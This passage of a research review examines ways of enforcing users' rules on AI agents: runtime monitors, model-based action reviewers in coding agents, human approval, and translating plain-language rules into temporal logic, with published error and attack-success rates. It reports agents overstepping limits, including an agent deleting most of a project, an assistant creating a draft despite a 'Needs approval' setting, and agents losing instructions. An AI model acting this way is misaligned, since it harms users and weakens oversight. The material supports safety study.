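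### Violations spread over several calls

A Progent rule tests the name and arguments of one call, so it can cap a single payment but cannot add up a day's payments. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for violations made up of calls that are each acceptable alone. In one example, an agent processes video from a moving car. One step estimates the camera's motion, and a later step uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. The rule requires the estimate to be validated before anything uses it, but the agent validates only the final output, so the system that plans the car's route may rely on faulty information about moving objects. VIGIL catches this by tracking the estimate from one call to the next.

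Li and colleagues compared the systems on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. VIGIL detected 69 of the violations and raised 8 false alarms. AgentSpec detected 34 and raised 12 false alarms, while Progent detected 40 and raised 47. VIGIL's advantage depends on the kind of violation. On a robot benchmark where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and AgentSpec performed almost equally well.

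In one of the violations VIGIL missed, an agent ran a script that created an archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check that the rule required in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so VIGIL's trace did not contain them. This case resembles the looped command in Summer Yue's inbox.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats each rule as a contract, with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract might assume that a company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. When something goes wrong, the monitor can report whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. The paper's system, ContrAgent, writes both parts in a version of LTL for finite traces and tracks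 them one event at a time. At the end of a session it also reminds the agent of unfulfilled duties, which would help with R4, "always answer my mother".

ContrAgent checks a set of contracts for conflicts by testing whether any trace could satisfy them all. This test can miss conflicts that arise only in some circumstances. For example, the rules "Answer my mother at once" and "Send nothing after 10 pm" would pass if both were plain guarantees, because a trace in which the mother never writes after 10 pm can satisfy both.

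Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service settings with explicit procedures. The agent used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt's blocking rate fell to 45 percent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98 percent. This supports the claim that an external rule can keep working when the model changes. But SOPBench supplies each procedure as a structured graph of conditions, which is far more precise than a sentence from an assistant's owner.

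### Combining different monitors

A temporal formula suits R2, while a check on message text suits R3, "do not tell strangers about my health". *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, which lets different kinds of monitors share one gate. Each monitor receives only the information it needs, and the gate translates the monitors' outputs into a common set of verdicts before it decides.

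Ferrando tested two monitors on scripted runs of an agent that repairs computer systems and reports on the incident. A temporal monitor checked for recent approval and a recent backup before a repair, and a second monitor checked the destination and text of each report. The runs contained six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe ones. The test is too small to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that each monitor caught unsafe requests the other missed.

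Ferrando also tested the gate without the label that tied each approval to an incident, and it accepted approval for one incident as approval for another. Using a single shared bit for R2 would cause a similar error.

Ferrando also sets out when a gate prevents harm. Besides covering every route to an action, the gate must handle actions one at a time, so that nothing changes between the check and the action. It must reject every unsafe request, and the action must not run if the gate rejects it or the monitor fails. The gate must also distinguish attempts from completed actions. If the monitor records a blocked attempt as a permanent violation, the gate may then refuse every later request, including safe ones.

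### Who writes the rules

The word "user" refers to different people in this work. Wang and colleagues describe AgentSpec as a language in which users define rules, but they also refer to experts who encode the predicates and developers who implement them in Python. In Agent-C's tests, the user is a simulated customer, and the adversarial tasks measure how well the rules restrain that customer. With a personal assistant, the user is instead the person who sets the limits.

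| System | Source of the rules | Source of the facts they use |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Researchers in the main tests | Python functions written by developers or a model |
| Agent-C | Developers | The trace and lookup functions from tool developers |
| Progent | A model, for each task | Tool names and arguments |
| VIGIL | Operators and the publishers of add-ons, with a model translating | The recorded trace |
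| ContrAgent | Researchers, with a model's help | A fixed vocabulary of tests |
| AgenticRV | Application developers | Application code |

A readable rule can still need a lot of work before it can be enforced. Most people could understand the transfer rule with a little explanation, but it does nothing until someone implements `is_to_family_member`. That function needs a list of relatives and a way to match a payee's account to the list. If it compared only first names, it would allow transfers to strangers who share a relative's first name.

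ContrAgent's fixed vocabulary avoids some of this programming. It includes a test of whether a value belongs to a given set, so a user could list relatives' account numbers instead of writing a function. AgenticRV requires more work. For the incident-response agent, it took 57 lines of code to turn events into the temporal monitor's inputs, 15 to classify reports, and 76 to connect the monitor.

Models can draft rules for AgentSpec and Agent-C, so users would not have to write the notation themselves, but someone would still have to check the drafts. The evaluations of all six systems used benchmarks, recorded runs or scripted workflows, and did not test whether lay people could write or read the rules. Shi and colleagues expect Progent's approvals to be a light burden because only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed one, but that figure does not measure whether people would make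 good decisions.

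## The case for judging each action as it comes

People who favour judging each action separately doubt that an assistant's owner could write the right rules in advance, even in a notation she found easy, because whether an action is acceptable often depends on details that emerge only during the task. Under R3, the assistant must not discuss her health with strangers, but she would probably want it to mention her penicillin allergy to a new dentist's receptionist. She could add an exception for dentists, and then find that she needs another for her travel insurer. Coding agents have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same command for uploading code can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code ends up.

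Most people will also never write a policy, and many who do write one that protects little. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python or a similar interpreter, which permits almost anything because an interpreter can run any program. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit in OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks switched off. If users of coding agents write rules like these, people without training seem unlikely to do better.

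A rule that usually works can also be wrong for a particular task. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

### A model as the judge

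A second language model can instead examine each proposed action. DynaGuard, the plain-language judge that Kamath and colleagues compared with Agent-C, works this way. GuardAgent also takes a plain-language policy, but Michael and Roesner classify it as a system in which a model writes new enforcement code for each request. They do not count this as deterministic enforcement, because the model's output can vary and hostile text can influence it.

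Two widely used coding agents adopted model review in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, and the company's documentation as of 24 November describe how Claude Code handles a proposed action:

1. The software applies the user's own "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. It suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to permit arbitrary programs.
2. Most file reading, and most editing inside the project folder, goes ahead without review.
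3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewing model, which receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls and the proposed action. It also receives a written policy that lists what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make.
4. The model allows or blocks the action. After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for another route.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the software goes back to asking the user.

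The reviewing model does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision. It does not receive the results of tool calls either, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. But this also means that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

Codex confines its agent to a sandbox, and its reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox. According to a May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can look up missing facts. It therefore has more context than Claude Code's reviewer, but is also more exposed to text that an attacker may have planted.

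Both products accept additions to the policy in plain language. The assistant's owner could write R3 in nearly her own words, and nobody would have to program a predicate for "stranger". The task still suits a programmer, though, because OpenAI advises users to copy the whole default policy into a settings file and edit it there.

Claude Code also takes limits from the conversation. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic says that if a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit. The agent cannot lift it by deciding that the user has finished reviewing. This is close to what Summer Yue wanted for her inbox, but compaction can remove the limit, as it could her instruction, because the software does not store it as a rule. The reviewer has to find it in the conversation again at each check. Zhong and colleagues counted 28 reports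 in which an agent had lost an instruction this way.

Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee. But rules that match the text of commands also have gaps. Zhong and colleagues point out that to forbid deletion, a user would have to block the usual delete command, several less common ones, the equivalent Python function and many other methods. A reviewing model can recognise a deletion even if nobody listed that method.

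### How often reviewing models are wrong

The makers have published these error rates for their reviewers:

| Reviewer and date | Test actions | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | – | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | – | 5.7% |
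| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% | – |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overreach | – | 9.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | – | 7% |

The 17 percent is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. R2, "delete nothing I have not confirmed", depends on the same judgement about consent, so a reviewer could mistake "tidy my inbox" for confirmation of every deletion that follows.

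Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with model review. In their illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions go to the reviewer, which denies seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asks the user in the other three.

Resistance to attack depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tested coding agents on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each scenario ten times. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against them with no reviewer at all, so the test shows little about what their reviewer adds. Codex's reviewer had a larger measured effect, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 percent to 5.83 percent. OpenAI released a newer version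 of that reviewer soon afterwards.

These tests cover dangers that matter to almost every programmer, such as leaked passwords and deleted files, but they don't measure how well a reviewer would apply one person's R3. The closest evidence comes from customer service, where agents supervised by DynaGuard still broke the written policy in about a quarter of tasks.

The makers do not rely on judgement alone to prevent the worst outcomes. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect reviewers of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. In Claude Code, "deny" rules apply in every mode. Anthropic also bars its browser agent from making purchases and permanently deleting emails, whatever the user's settings, according to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (version of 30 August 2026).

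### Opacity

An expert can tell the owner of an assistant exactly what a formula forbids, but nobody can do the same for a reviewing model. The owner may not even know that such a model is making decisions for her.

Michael and Roesner encountered this when they tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each kind of Gmail action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When asked, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. An unsent draft does little harm, but no setting would have let Claude write drafts while requiring it to ask every time. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it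 to Anthropic on 2 July.

They also found that once a user had let the desktop agent Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, the app had no control for revoking that access. New sessions started without it, but old sessions kept it and could use it again when the user reopened them.

Since June, both companies have moved further towards automatic review:

- Claude Code's auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. By 24 November Anthropic listed it as the standard starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.
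- In an update of 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.
- A Codex release in August added a command-line option that hands approvals to the reviewer, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*.

Some controls are clearer than those Michael and Roesner encountered. At the end of August 2026, users of Anthropic's browser agent could see which sites they had approved and revoke each approval. The three connector settings remained, at least for organisations. In *Claude*, a how-to note from the same month, the developer Hartherz says that "Needs approval" counts as permission when auto mode is on. If that is right, users who choose "Needs approval" because they want to be asked may never be asked with auto mode on.

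The makers can reply that their policies are open to inspection. OpenAI publishes the default policy for Codex's reviewer, and Claude Code prints its full list of rules on request. Both products show users recent blocks and let them approve a blocked action. This helps with wrongful blocks, which users tend to notice anyway because the work stalls. A wrongful approval doesn't stall the work, so the user would have to find it in the session record. She can also read the model's instructions in the published policy, but she cannot tell from them how the model will judge an action involving her dentist.

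### The user as the judge

When an agent asks the user to approve each action, she doesn't have to explain her preferences to a machine. She already knows who counts as a stranger and which facts about her health she minds sharing. Four of the five agents that Michael and Roesner examined relied on this kind of approval at least sometimes. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that required a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance.

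Approval works best when decisions are rare and the user can see what will happen. OpenAI's *Notes de version* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, introduced on 13 November, which shows the user the merchant, items, total and card before each purchase. The user then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. But a screen like this would not be enough to enforce R1, the daily limit per person, because the owner would have to remember what she had already paid that person that day.

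Coding agents ask for approval far more often, and their users approve nearly everything. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness. An experiment in the August report is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

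The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and the result favours a product of the company that published it. But the refusal rate fell during the sessions, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Low stakes alone would not explain that decline, although people who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

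The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, dated February 2024 to March 2026, show how approval fails in real use. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to decide. Some cases fall into both groups. One request showed only a command to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file and received a dense line of shell code to approve.

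These counts do not show how often approval fails. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. The rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws with no known victim, and people rarely publish a report when an approval request prevents harm.

### Asking less often

People seem to pay more attention when they're asked to approve something larger and easier to understand. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 percent of requests for single actions.

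Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to the results of the agent's work. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps every change an agent makes in a separate store. At the end of the session the user sees which files the agent added, altered or deleted, and only the user can make the changes permanent. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

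In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed fewer responses from the user. A mail program could hold deletions in the same way, which would have let Yue inspect a list of them instead of rushing to her computer. Sent emails and payments are harder to reverse, because other people may act on them at once.

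Another way to ask less often is to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied this for personal data. They asked 203 American adults, recruited online, to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. Participants could choose always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. Five questions included data that the tool did not need.

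Preferences depended on the subject. Participants chose "always share" in 55.6 percent of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2 percent of those about finance. Many people were consistent within a subject. About 85 percent either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and for smart-home devices, but only 32 to 44 percent did so for shopping, finance and travel.

The predictor combines two methods. A language model receives examples of the user's earlier decisions and estimates the next one. Collaborative filtering, a technique that online shops use for recommendations, estimates it from the decisions of similar people. Together they predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the system answered only if it was confident and left the other decisions to the user. With no record of the user's own decisions, accuracy was 66.9 percent.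 Examples from one to four earlier tasks improved it by 10.8 percent.

But a predictor's accuracy here measures how often it matches people's choices, and Wu and colleagues found that people often shared too much. No participant made the appropriate choice about every piece of data, and only 18.7 percent chose appropriately for at least 90 percent of the pieces. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. A predictor that matched every choice would repeat these mistakes, and users would no longer see the question that might have made them reconsider.

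The user would also need a way to correct what the system had learned. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems for user-level permissions proposed between 2024 and 2026, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others adjust their policies according to what the user allows or denies, and the user can't prevent or reverse the adjustment.

The survey identifies three aims in this research: little effort for the user (twelve systems), formal specification of the policy (eleven) and deterministic enforcement (twelve). Of the twelve systems that spare the user effort, five also enforce policies deterministically and two use formal specifications, but none does both. Michael and Roesner see no technical obstacle to combining all three. The closest systems are AC4A, which accepts plain language but lacks a fully worked-out formalism, and PRUDENTIA, which has formal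 rules but prompts the user too often.

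## The case for translating plain language into checked rules

Under the third approach, a model interprets the user's words once, whereas a reviewing model has to interpret them again for every action. When the owner of an assistant says "delete nothing I have not confirmed", a model turns her sentence into a formula or a short program, and ordinary software runs that check on every delete command. The software stores the check outside the conversation, so compaction cannot remove it, and the check gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same.

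This approach could meet all three of the aims in Michael and Roesner's survey at once. A model that reviews an agent's actions may apply a rule correctly one time and misread it the next, but a mistranslated rule is wrong in the same way every time. Someone can therefore test and repair the rule before relying on it. If nobody does, the software will keep enforcing the mistake.

### From a sentence to a gate

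English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, divide the translation into three steps. For R2 they might go like this:

1. Lifting. The software finds the phrases that refer to things the assistant can do or observe, and replaces them with placeholders. R2 becomes "never prop1 without an earlier prop2", where prop1 stands for deleting a message and prop2 for the owner's confirmation.
2. Translation. A model turns the remaining structure into a formula, G ( prop1 → O prop2 ), which means that prop1 always requires an earlier prop2.
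3. Grounding. The software links each placeholder to the assistant's real tools and data. Here prop1 becomes delete(x) and prop2 becomes confirm(x), for the same message x.

Lifting helps because many sentences share a structure. "Pay no bill I have not checked" has the same formula as R2, so a model that can translate one should be able to translate the other.

Grounding determines what the rule protects. A mail service may have separate tools for archiving a message, moving it to the trash and emptying the trash. If prop1 covers only permanent deletion, R2 would not have protected the messages that Summer Yue's agent archived or trashed. If the software linked prop2 to a calendar tool that confirms meetings, the formula would have the right structure, but the owner's real confirmations would never satisfy it.

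English and colleagues treat grounding as a series of multiple-choice questions. Their system, GinSign, first picks a predicate from the list that the application supports. Each predicate takes a fixed number of arguments of fixed types, so GinSign then considers only items of the right type for each argument. For example, it could never put a person where a message belongs. A small language model makes both choices and reads the candidates as part of its input, so developers can swap in a new list without retraining the model.

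They compared GinSign with an earlier system, Lang2LTL, on instructions for traffic lights, search-and-rescue robots and warehouses. Both systems got the logical structure right every time. These are the shares of formulas that were still right after grounding:

| System | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL | 73.6% | 59.0% | 38.8% |
| GinSign | 98.3% | 93.4% | 95.0% |

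The warehouse was hard for Lang2LTL because people called items by different names than the system did. An assistant's owner would cause the same problem by saying "my landlord" when her bank lists the payee as a property company.

GinSign's scores come from lists it had seen in training. When English and colleagues tested it on predicates withheld from training, it chose correctly 83 to 93 percent of the time instead of always. The lists were also short, with four to seven predicates and at most 175 possible arguments, and they did not change during use, whereas a mailbox changes by the hour. GinSign also links phrases only to particular named things, but R2 applies to any message, and R1 involves a sum of money and a period of time. English and colleagues leave numbers, time limits and words like "every" to future work.

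### Correcting one piece of a translation

If a formula comes out wrong, nl2spec (Cosler et al., 2023) lets the user correct part of it rather than start again with a different sentence. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) explain in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* that the model produces, along with the formula, a small dictionary that pairs each fragment of the sentence with a fragment of logic. The user can edit one pair, and the model uses the edited dictionary to translate the sentence again.

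Suppose the model pairs "I have not confirmed" with "not confirm(x)". That fragment refers only to the present moment, so the rule would require a confirmation at the same moment as the deletion and would block every deletion. Changing the fragment to "not once confirm(x)" fixes the rule. Whoever makes this edit must understand the difference between the two fragments. Whether untrained users can do that is a separate question.

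Other systems translate plain language into rules for agents. VeriSafe Agent, built for agents that operate phone apps, turns the user's instruction into a formal specification and checks the agent's actions against it before they take effect. Because the specification comes from the task, it is closer to a task boundary than to a standing rule. AC4A turns plain language into permissions, which suit rules about what an agent may access better than rules about the order of events.

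### Rules from corrections

Many people will correct an agent long before they write rules for it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *TellOnce*, a system for coding agents, around that habit. When a user writes something like "You left debug files again", TellOnce determines whether the complaint should change the agent's behaviour in later tasks and, if so, turns it into a rule. It does not modify the agent's model.

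TellOnce first determines how long a correction should last and where it applies. It does not store temporary limits such as "For this refactor only, add no dependencies," but it turns "In this project, do not add new dependencies" into a rule for that project. Later corrections can revise or replace a rule, but TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back. If the user's meaning is unclear, it creates no rule.

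In a test with 192 instructions, TellOnce stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones, and none of the 48 temporary ones or the 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. Two judges agreed that it had kept the meaning of 105 of the 120 lasting instructions, so about one in eight was lost or distorted before anyone tried to check it.

Each rule then has one of four outcomes:

- a programmatic check, when ordinary code can determine whether the agent complied;
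- a model-based check, when the rule needs interpretation;
- guidance only, when the rule is clear but TellOnce cannot produce a reliable check, so the agent sees the rule and nothing enforces it;
- no activation, when the meaning remains ambiguous.

The programmatic checks cover only rules that apply everywhere without conditions or exceptions. They can require certain fields in a structured reply, limit the number of words, or compare a field with a fixed value. R2 depends on an earlier event, so it would need a model-based check. The instructions for that check stay the same from one action to the next, but a model still has to apply them and can do so incorrectly.

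Before TellOnce activates a check, a model writes three to nine examples in which the agent follows the rule, breaks it, or does something the rule does not cover. A separate model call labels these examples without seeing the intended answers. If any label differs from the intended answer, TellOnce rejects the check. Otherwise, it runs the check on every example, and each result must match the label. TellOnce can revise a failed check up to three times.

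This should catch careless errors, but Zhou and colleagues used one model, GPT-6 Luna, to write the checks, label the examples and judge compliance during the task. If that model consistently misreads a phrase, the error could pass every stage. TellOnce does not have the user, who is the one who knows what she meant, label any examples.

Many rules never get a check. In a separate test of 31 correctly stated rules, 19 could not be judged reliably from what the software could observe, and TellOnce declined to write a check for any of them. It produced a validated check for eight of the other 12.

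### What TellOnce's checks added

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether agents follow preferences that they have been told about. They took the preferences from one person's history with coding agents, covering about two months, and prepared 19 tasks with 29 points to check. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
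| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in the prompt | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules compiled into explicit criteria and checked during the task | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made no real difference, while compiling and checking them added about 16 percentage points. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan and then did not follow it. These results come from one user, so the percentages could be quite different for someone else.

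The larger test used ClawArena, a set of tasks in which information keeps changing, and the travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. Simulated users with fixed preferences corrected the agents on some tasks. The researchers then froze what each agent had learned and gave it new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the share of answers that broke at least one preference, so an answer that followed nine preferences and broke one counts as a violation.

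| Test and model | No memory | Relevant rules in the prompt | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

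Most of the improvement came from learning the rules. Checking them reduced violations by another 15 or 16 points on ClawArena but by less than three on MemoryArena, and many violations remained. The agents completed about as many tasks with TellOnce as without it.

The simulated users are a weakness. GPT-6 Luna both played them and scored the violations. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with records from five AI researchers and found that it predicted well when a person would correct the agent, but identified the preference behind the correction only two-thirds of the time.

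TellOnce is also too lenient to serve as the gate for R2. It can block an action in advance, but if a check returns "unknown", the action goes ahead. After three requests for revision, it delivers the work and records any remaining violations. These choices are reasonable for preferences about tidiness or style, which most of its rules cover. For email deletion, the owner would want the action blocked unless the check passes.

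The number of rules also matters, because TellOnce selects the relevant ones for each task. It found 93 percent of the relevant rules in a library of 47 but only 80 percent in a library of 497. A gate that runs every formula on every call has no selection step, so it cannot miss a rule this way.

### How often models write the right formula

TellOnce's rules are sentences with instructions for checking them. How well models write temporal logic is a separate question, and published results range from 7 to 97 percent.

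*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports the lowest figures. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on requirements from 13 technical fields, including medical devices and home automation. The paper's own system first writes a restricted form of English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", which a conventional program converts into a formula. Training rewarded the system for formulas that a logic checker accepted. Accuracy fell from 27.8 to 16.7 percent when the model wrote formulas directly, without the restricted English.

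Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. GPT 5.2 did best, getting 83 percent right on a single attempt, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview (81 percent), Claude Opus 4.5 (75), Gemini 2.5 Flash (73), Llama 3.3 Nemotron (69) and GPT 5-mini (63).

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-5.2, on sentences whose domain phrases had already been replaced with placeholders. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, once each on three tests.

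| Study | Translator | Test | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | Three general models from 2024 | Requirements from 13 fields | 7.1–15.4% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | NeuroNL2LTL | The same requirements | 27.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Sentences with placeholders | 35–50% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Six general models | 15 software requirements | 63–83% |
| Schön and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Robot that visits places and moves objects | 91.0% |
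| Schön and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Nested sentences about colours | 74.0% |
| Schön and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% |

GPT-6 Astra scored within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 on each of the three tests.

Newer models do better, but that can't fully explain the difference in scores, because GPT-5.2 scored 83 percent in one study and at most 50 percent in another. The tests also differ in several ways.

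One difference between the studies is how they graded the formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa graded them by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement. The other studies used software to test whether each formula was equivalent to a single reference answer, so a reasonable reading of an unclear sentence could count as wrong. Wang and colleagues found that 114 instructions in their benchmark had conflicting reference answers. A much smaller model trained on that benchmark's examples made errors only about 2 percent of the time, which suggests that many of GPT-5.2's errors came from not knowing the benchmark's conventions.

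Newcomb and Ochoa's models made up their own propositions, so they did not have to match them to given definitions. Quansah and Bonnah defined every proposition and required the models to use those definitions. The general models often used names that did not match the definitions, or invented new ones. Requiring set definitions is the more realistic test for an assistant's gate, because a formula about a proposition that the software cannot observe enforces nothing.

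The formulas also differ in complexity. Quansah and Bonnah's have five nested levels on average and as many as 22. R2 has four, and most personal rules are probably similar. Schön and colleagues' rover perhaps most resembles a well-designed assistant, because its developers fixed a list of 36 propositions and a small set of rule types in advance. Their results suggest that a current model could translate most short rules correctly under those conditions, although none of these studies tested personal rules.

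A rule about someone's health is private, so its owner might prefer to translate it on her own device. Schön and colleagues built small translators that choose from fixed answers instead of writing text. One version answers questions such as whether the robot must avoid a place, and which place. Software assembles the formula from the answers, so the formula is always well formed. On the rover commands, this version was right 95.4 percent of the time and took about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

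### Rules that models write for agents

The rules for language-model agents look different from robot commands, and there is less evidence about them. AgentSpec used OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, to write rules for a household robot and a simulated car. On the robot tasks, 95.56 percent of what the rules flagged was hazardous (precision), and they caught 70.96 percent of the hazards (recall). With these rules, the car obeyed the law in five of eight scenarios. The hand-written rules had missed nothing in either test.

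When rules have high precision but lower recall, an end user sees few false alarms and might conclude that the rules are working, because nothing alerts her to the hazards they miss.

Models can also draft formulas for Agent-C, which would enforce an incomplete draft as faithfully as a complete one.

### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Software can reject some bad translations. NeuroNL2LTL discards formulas that it cannot parse, that no trace could satisfy, or that every trace satisfies. These tests caught only 28.4 percent of its errors. The rest were formulas that passed all three tests but differed in meaning from the plain-language original.

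This could happen with R2. Swapping its two halves gives G ( confirm(x) → O delete(x) ), which means that the owner may confirm a message only after the agent has deleted it. Some traces satisfy this formula and others break it, so it passes all three tests. Used as a gate, it would let the agent delete every message in the inbox without confirmation.

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors. In 41, the model had grouped the parts of the formula wrongly. In 28, it had confused "until" with a similar operator, such as the weaker version that does not require the awaited event to happen. Most of the rest involved the wrong propositions.

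Exceptions caused particular trouble in Newcomb and Ochoa's tests. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly on only 17 percent of attempts. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when one did. Someone who tells an assistant "you may delete newsletters, except the ones from my daughter's school" could get the same kind of formula, which would not protect the school's newsletters.

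The models also tended to leave out half of a two-sided rule. Under one requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many of the formulas covered the speaker but not the listeners, or the reverse, and only 27 percent of attempts were right. Newcomb and Ochoa found that requirements about exceptions or different roles could be hard to translate even when they looked short or simple.

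### Sentences with more than one meaning

Sometimes a plain-language rule has no single right formula. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", which doesn't specify whether the grant comes in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. R2 has similar gaps. For example, the owner has not said whether her confirmation still counts after she restores a message from the trash.

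A model that has to turn an ambiguous instruction into a formula will choose one reading without mentioning it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) studied the same behavior in programs that models write. For instance, an instruction to return the nth term of a sequence leaves open whether counting starts at zero or one. Models wrote 600 sets of tests for tasks that each had one deliberate ambiguity, and 42.7 percent of the sets contained no test that could distinguish the two readings.

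The first step in Mitsui's remedy is to name the open question. A model then writes two throwaway programs that differ only on that point, and software looks for an input on which they give different results. The user picks between the two results. The system keeps the example and the user's choice to guide the model and test what it writes.

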